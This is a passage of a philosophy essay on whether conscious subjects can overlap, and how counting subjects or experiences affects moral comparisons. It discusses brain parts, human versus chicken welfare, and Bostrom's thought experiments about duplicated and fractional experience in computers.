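Simon and Cutter think these results are so implausible that they count against physicalism, which seems to lead to them. Cutter admits that this can look backwards. It would be silly, for example, to argue that recycling must help the environment because otherwise we would have no duty to recycle. We should find out whether recycling helps before deciding whether we have the duty.

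Cutter accepts this about recycling but thinks moral beliefs can sometimes be evidence about what the world is like. In Cutter's view, philosophy tries to bring all our beliefs into an orderly whole, and beliefs basic to our moral thinking deserve some weight. For example, Cutter thinks we can reasonably reject the claim that the only things that exist are masses of atoms that can't survive losing a single atom. Part of the reason is that this claim fits so badly with the belief that we are bound by promises we made last month.

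Mørch has two doubts about moral arguments against overlapping consciousness. The moral intuitions behind them aren't clearly stronger or better founded than the direct intuition that conscious things can't overlap, so they won't persuade someone who already doubts that intuition. It is also uncertain whether overlap would have the moral consequences these arguments draw from it.

Cutter is right that the recycling case is special. We can measure the effects of recycling, but nobody knows how to count the subjects in a brain, so there is less to override our moral beliefs about brains. But when we formed the belief that brain size doesn't affect a patient's claim, we assumed that each patient is one subject. Suppose doctors discovered that some patients' bodies contained a second person, silent and in pain. We would think these patients should get the painkiller first. We wouldn't conclude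 from our earlier belief in equal claims that the second person wasn't there.

The unwelcome result could also come from the way we count. In *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* (2024), Roelofs concludes that the moral, metaphysical and phenomenological arguments against overlapping minds all fail. According to Segal, Roelofs replies to Simon that Hedonic Beneficence is true only if we count almost identical experiencers as one, as David Lewis suggested we do with clouds. We can't tell from everyday morality whether to count this way or strictly, because we ordinarily assume that the two methods give the same number. Segal answers that once someone asks the question, it is overwhelmingly plausible that we should count strictly.

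Segal's answer has some force, because if there were a second sufferer, counting it together with the first would not make its suffering matter less. Roelofs needs a reason why the suffering of an almost identical subject adds nothing to the total.

### Humans and chickens

How we count could also affect how we divide money between helping people and helping animals. Fischer and colleagues doubt on functionalist grounds that small clusters of neurons are conscious, but they also consider what would follow if some were. A chicken's brain has about 220 million neurons, and a human's has 86 billion. If there were one conscious subsystem for every 220 million neurons, a chicken would have one and a human would have roughly 400. If all of these subsystems were in pain whenever the whole animal seemed to be, there would be about 400 times as much pain in a human as in a chicken that seemed to be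 in equal pain.

A person can doubt this and still find that it matters. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that such subsystems would be conscious in isolation, and 0.2 to the claim that, if so, they are also conscious inside a larger system. The expected number of subjects in a human is then:

0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17

So someone who thinks there is only a 4 per cent chance that people have conscious subsystems would still count a human as 17 subjects for each chicken. Smaller subsystems give larger numbers. Some insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons, and a human brain could contain 8.6 million separate clusters of 10,000. Someone who gives a probability of only 0.05 to each of the two claims, and to the claim that clusters this small can be conscious, would still expect a human to contain about 1,076 subjects.

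Fischer and colleagues recommend against acting on these figures. Conscious subsystems might not feel pleasure or pain, or their pleasures and pains might be unrelated to what the whole person reports. If we can't tell whether an action would make them better or worse off, its possible benefits and harms to them cancel out.

They also argue that the figures would not justify moving money from chickens to people, because chickens have subsystems too. They cite estimates, without endorsing them, that corporate campaigns for chicken welfare do between 5,000 and 45,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, if we value human and chicken welfare equally. Even if the lowest estimate were ten times too high, the campaigns would do 500 times as much good, which is enough to outweigh a factor of 400.

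If we count subsystems, we should probably also give more weight to tiny animals. Theories on which a small cluster of neurons is conscious tend to imply that a mite is conscious too. A human body carries about 1.5 to 2.5 million mites, which together have around 1 per cent as many neurons as the person's brain. There are also an estimated 20 quadrillion ants. Someone who took conscious subsystems seriously might therefore have to spend far more on studying the welfare of small invertebrates, and perhaps put their welfare ahead of that of humans.

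Fischer and colleagues' last reason is that the probabilities are low and could easily change. Nobody knows how to test for conscious subsystems, and someone could just as easily propose that smaller brains have more intense pains because they have fewer resources for dealing with pain. Until there is better evidence, Fischer and colleagues suggest being roughly neutral between types of brain, or at least strictly limiting how much money depends on the idea.

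The comparison with chickens assumes that the subsystems don't overlap, as Fischer and colleagues state in a footnote, but the removal argument gives no reason to assume this. A human brain has about 390 times as many parts that leave out just one neuron as a chicken's brain does, about 150,000 times as many that leave out two, and about 10^26 times as many that leave out ten. If every one of these parts counted, the comparison would favour humans on any estimate of what chicken campaigns achieve. The result would be the same even for someone who gave the idea one chance in a billion of being true.

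This makes the appeal to fragile probabilities more important, since it is the only one of these reasons that would still keep the comparison from being so one-sided. Fischer and colleagues also suggest giving some weight to decision rules that don't let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes determine every decision. But the size of the number is also a reason to question whether each overlapping part should count.

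### Counting subjects or counting experiences

Simon's argument and the comparison with chickens both count subjects. If the woman's whole brain and her brain minus N share one token headache, we could count headaches instead. The doctor would then be choosing between two headaches, one for each patient, and the number of neurons would not matter.

Counting experiences works less well when two subjects share very little. Suppose a device lets two friends share the token sensations from one hand and nothing else. If someone hits that hand with a hammer, both friends are in agony, and this seems about as bad as two unconnected people each having a crushed hand. If we counted the agony only once, we might give painkillers to two strangers in moderate pain instead of to the friends.

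Mørch mentions a proposal by Roelofs and Sebo (2024) as a possible reply to Simon. They count each token experience once, but hold that much of what makes an experience good or bad is what it contributes to the rest of a subject's mental life. When the hammer hits the hand, each friend has their own fear and frustrated wishes, and we count these separately because they are separate experiences. The proposal would also fit the Hogan twins' opposite reactions to ketchup, if the twins share the taste.

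Suppose a painful sensation contributes 2 units of badness in itself and the distress around it contributes 8. The results are:

- Two unconnected people, each with a pain like this: 2 + 8 + 2 + 8 = 20
- Two friends who share only the sensation: 2 + 8 + 8 = 18
- A whole brain and the same brain minus N, which share both: 2 + 8 = 10

So the two friends count for almost as much as two people, and the overlapping brains count for one. But if the shared sensation contributed 8 units and each friend's distress only 2, the friends' total would be 12, and we would be treating their two agonies as little worse than one, which would total 10. The proposal therefore gives the expected results only if most of the badness lies outside the shared sensation.

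There is some evidence that how good or bad a sensation is depends on the rest of the experience. People seek out frightening films and exhausting climbs, and sensations that would be miserable elsewhere seem to make these experiences better. But some pains seem awful whatever else is going on. Roelofs and Sebo can reply that we are unable to stop such a pain from making everything else unpleasant, and that someone with enough training in meditation might feel the same pain and not mind it. This reply is hard to test, because a person who no longer minds a pain may be feeling a different pain.

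A very strong version of the proposal, on which only a subject's total experience is good or bad, has another problem. Suppose that leaving out a few thousand neurons removes one faint sound from what a part experiences. Its total experience then differs from the woman's, and we would apparently have to count the unpleasantness of both. There might be billions of parts with slightly different totals, so the bigger brain would again count for more. To avoid this, Roelofs and Sebo have to say that two almost identical total experiences count for hardly more than one, which is close to Roelofs's earlier reply to Simon.

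Cutter objects to counting experiences at all, because doing so treats subjects as mere "value receptacles", which matter only for the experiences they contain. Cutter suggests that if one person has an intense pain, making someone else feel the same token pain would be worse. Roelofs and Sebo's proposal largely answers this, since the other person's own distress would count as an addition. Cutter's example is also most convincing when the other person would otherwise be comfortable, and the brain minus N was never going to be comfortable while the woman had a headache.

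Cutter's other objection is that counting experiences wouldn't reduce the number. Suppose a pain is a brain event made up of many smaller events, such as neurons firing and particles moving. The slightly smaller event that leaves out one particle's movement should be a pain too, by the same reasoning that led from the brain to the brain minus N. There would then be as many pains as there are ways to leave out a few small events.

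Roelofs's comparison of experiences with scratches doesn't answer this objection, because the objection doesn't require us to count by subjects. But it is a problem only if we measure suffering by listing pains and adding them up. If the amount of pain is like a person's weight, overlapping events don't add to it, however many of them count as pains. We then need to explain what an amount of pain is, and the best case to study is one in which a single system gradually becomes two.

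### One computer becoming two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or only one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world, so there seems to be no moral objection to making the copy.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends Unification with a case in which two identical brains lie at opposite ends of an operating table and receive the same inputs. A surgeon swaps small matching pieces between them, one pair at a time, until the brains have changed places. If you were one of these brains, there would be no moment at which you crossed the table, yet you would end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about persons. At every moment there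 are two lumps of brain matter, and each can have its own experience, whatever we say about which person has moved.

Bostrom's main argument against Unification is that the universe is probably infinite, so every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. If identical experiences count as one, nobody could ever add a pain or a pleasure, because each of them already exists. Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. We think the background radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin because that is what instruments show. In an infinite universe some people misread their instruments and see 3.1, but they are rare. Under Unification these misreadings would no longer be rare, because each possible experience of reading 2.7 or 3.1 would count only once, however many people had it.

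Bostrom adds that, on Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has been in, and stop two minutes later. A defender can avoid this by saying that all the matching brains produce the same experience together, so none of them ever stops. But this doesn't answer the other two arguments, which together make Unification hard to accept. Bostrom's moral argument, like Cutter's, goes from what matters morally to how many experiences there are.

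To find out when one experience becomes two, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines such a computer made of copper wires. We draw an imaginary plane along the middle of every wire, replace the plane with a thin insulating sheet, and pull the two halves apart. This leaves two computers running the same program in step. Drawing the plane changes nothing, and moving insulated halves apart can't create a mind, so the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in. Before the insulation, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. With the insulation in place, the halves work independently and could respond to different inputs.

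This bears on the brain minus N, though Bostrom doesn't discuss it. Even before the insulation goes in, each half of the computer could run the program alone. Someone who applies the removal argument to the halves would conclude that each is already conscious, making three subjects with the whole. A wire can also be divided lengthwise in countless ways, so if every such subject counted separately, a computer with thicker wires would suffer more than one with thinner wires. Under Bostrom's test, the computer has one stream of experience until the halves can work independently. The whole brain and the brain minus N can't work independently either, so by the same test the woman has one headache, however many subjects share it.

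No current crosses the plane even before the insulation goes in, so the sheet doesn't stop anything that was happening. But the test implies that a device sliding the sheets in and out would double the amount of pain each time it inserted them and halve it each time it removed them, even though the same signals would go through the same places. People who think that experience depends only on what actually happens in a system, and not on what would have happened if something had gone wrong, will find this hard to believe.

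### Fractions of a pain

Bostrom describes two ways of separating the computer gradually. One is to insulate its components one at a time. At first this would duplicate no experience, because a single component is too simple to have one. Once the separated stretch of circuitry was large enough and stayed separate for long enough, it would have part of the original experience, and that part would exist twice. As we insulated more components, more parts of the experience would be duplicated, each of them completely.

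Alternatively, we could put a very thin sheet through every component at once and slowly thicken it, making signals less and less likely to cross. No part of the computer would separate before the others, so no part of the experience could double before the rest.

A simpler case with the same feature is a single computer made of unreliable logic gates. An AND gate, for example, should output 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose that each gate follows its rule only 99 per cent of the time, but that by luck they all follow their rules throughout one run. If the gates were perfectly reliable, the run would produce an experience. If their outputs were pure chance, the computer would match the program only by coincidence, and Bostrom thinks that it would have no experience. We can vary the reliability of the gates smoothly between these extremes.

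Bostrom finds it implausible that a complete experience appears at some exact level of gate reliability. It also can't appear piece by piece, because all the gates are equally unreliable. So the quantity of the experience must vary while its quality stays the same. One computer might have 0.85 of a mind. If a pain went from 1 unit to 0.3, it would feel exactly as bad to whoever had it, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have identical headaches.

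Bostrom's case differs from the intermediate cases that Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe, in which it is unclear whether a small workspace is a subject at all. In Bostrom's case, how the experience feels is fixed, and only the amount varies. Bostrom allows that someone could instead call it indeterminate whether the computer runs the program. Fractions would then be a way of making our idea of a mind more precise.

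The argument depends on the claim that a lucky run of unreliable gates has less experience than a reliable run through the same states. Someone could say that the two runs have the same experience because the same things happen in them, but they would then have to say the same about a run that went right by pure chance. Fractional quantity is a reasonable way out of this dilemma for people who think that experience comes from running a program.

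But it has a moral consequence much like the one Simon found absurd. Neurons are not perfectly reliable either, and some people's may be more reliable than others'. If two patients had headaches that felt exactly the same, the doctor might have to give the painkiller to the one with more reliable neurons, because there would be more pain in that patient's head. Bostrom can't simply dismiss this as irrelevant, because he argued against Unification partly because its moral consequences are implausible.
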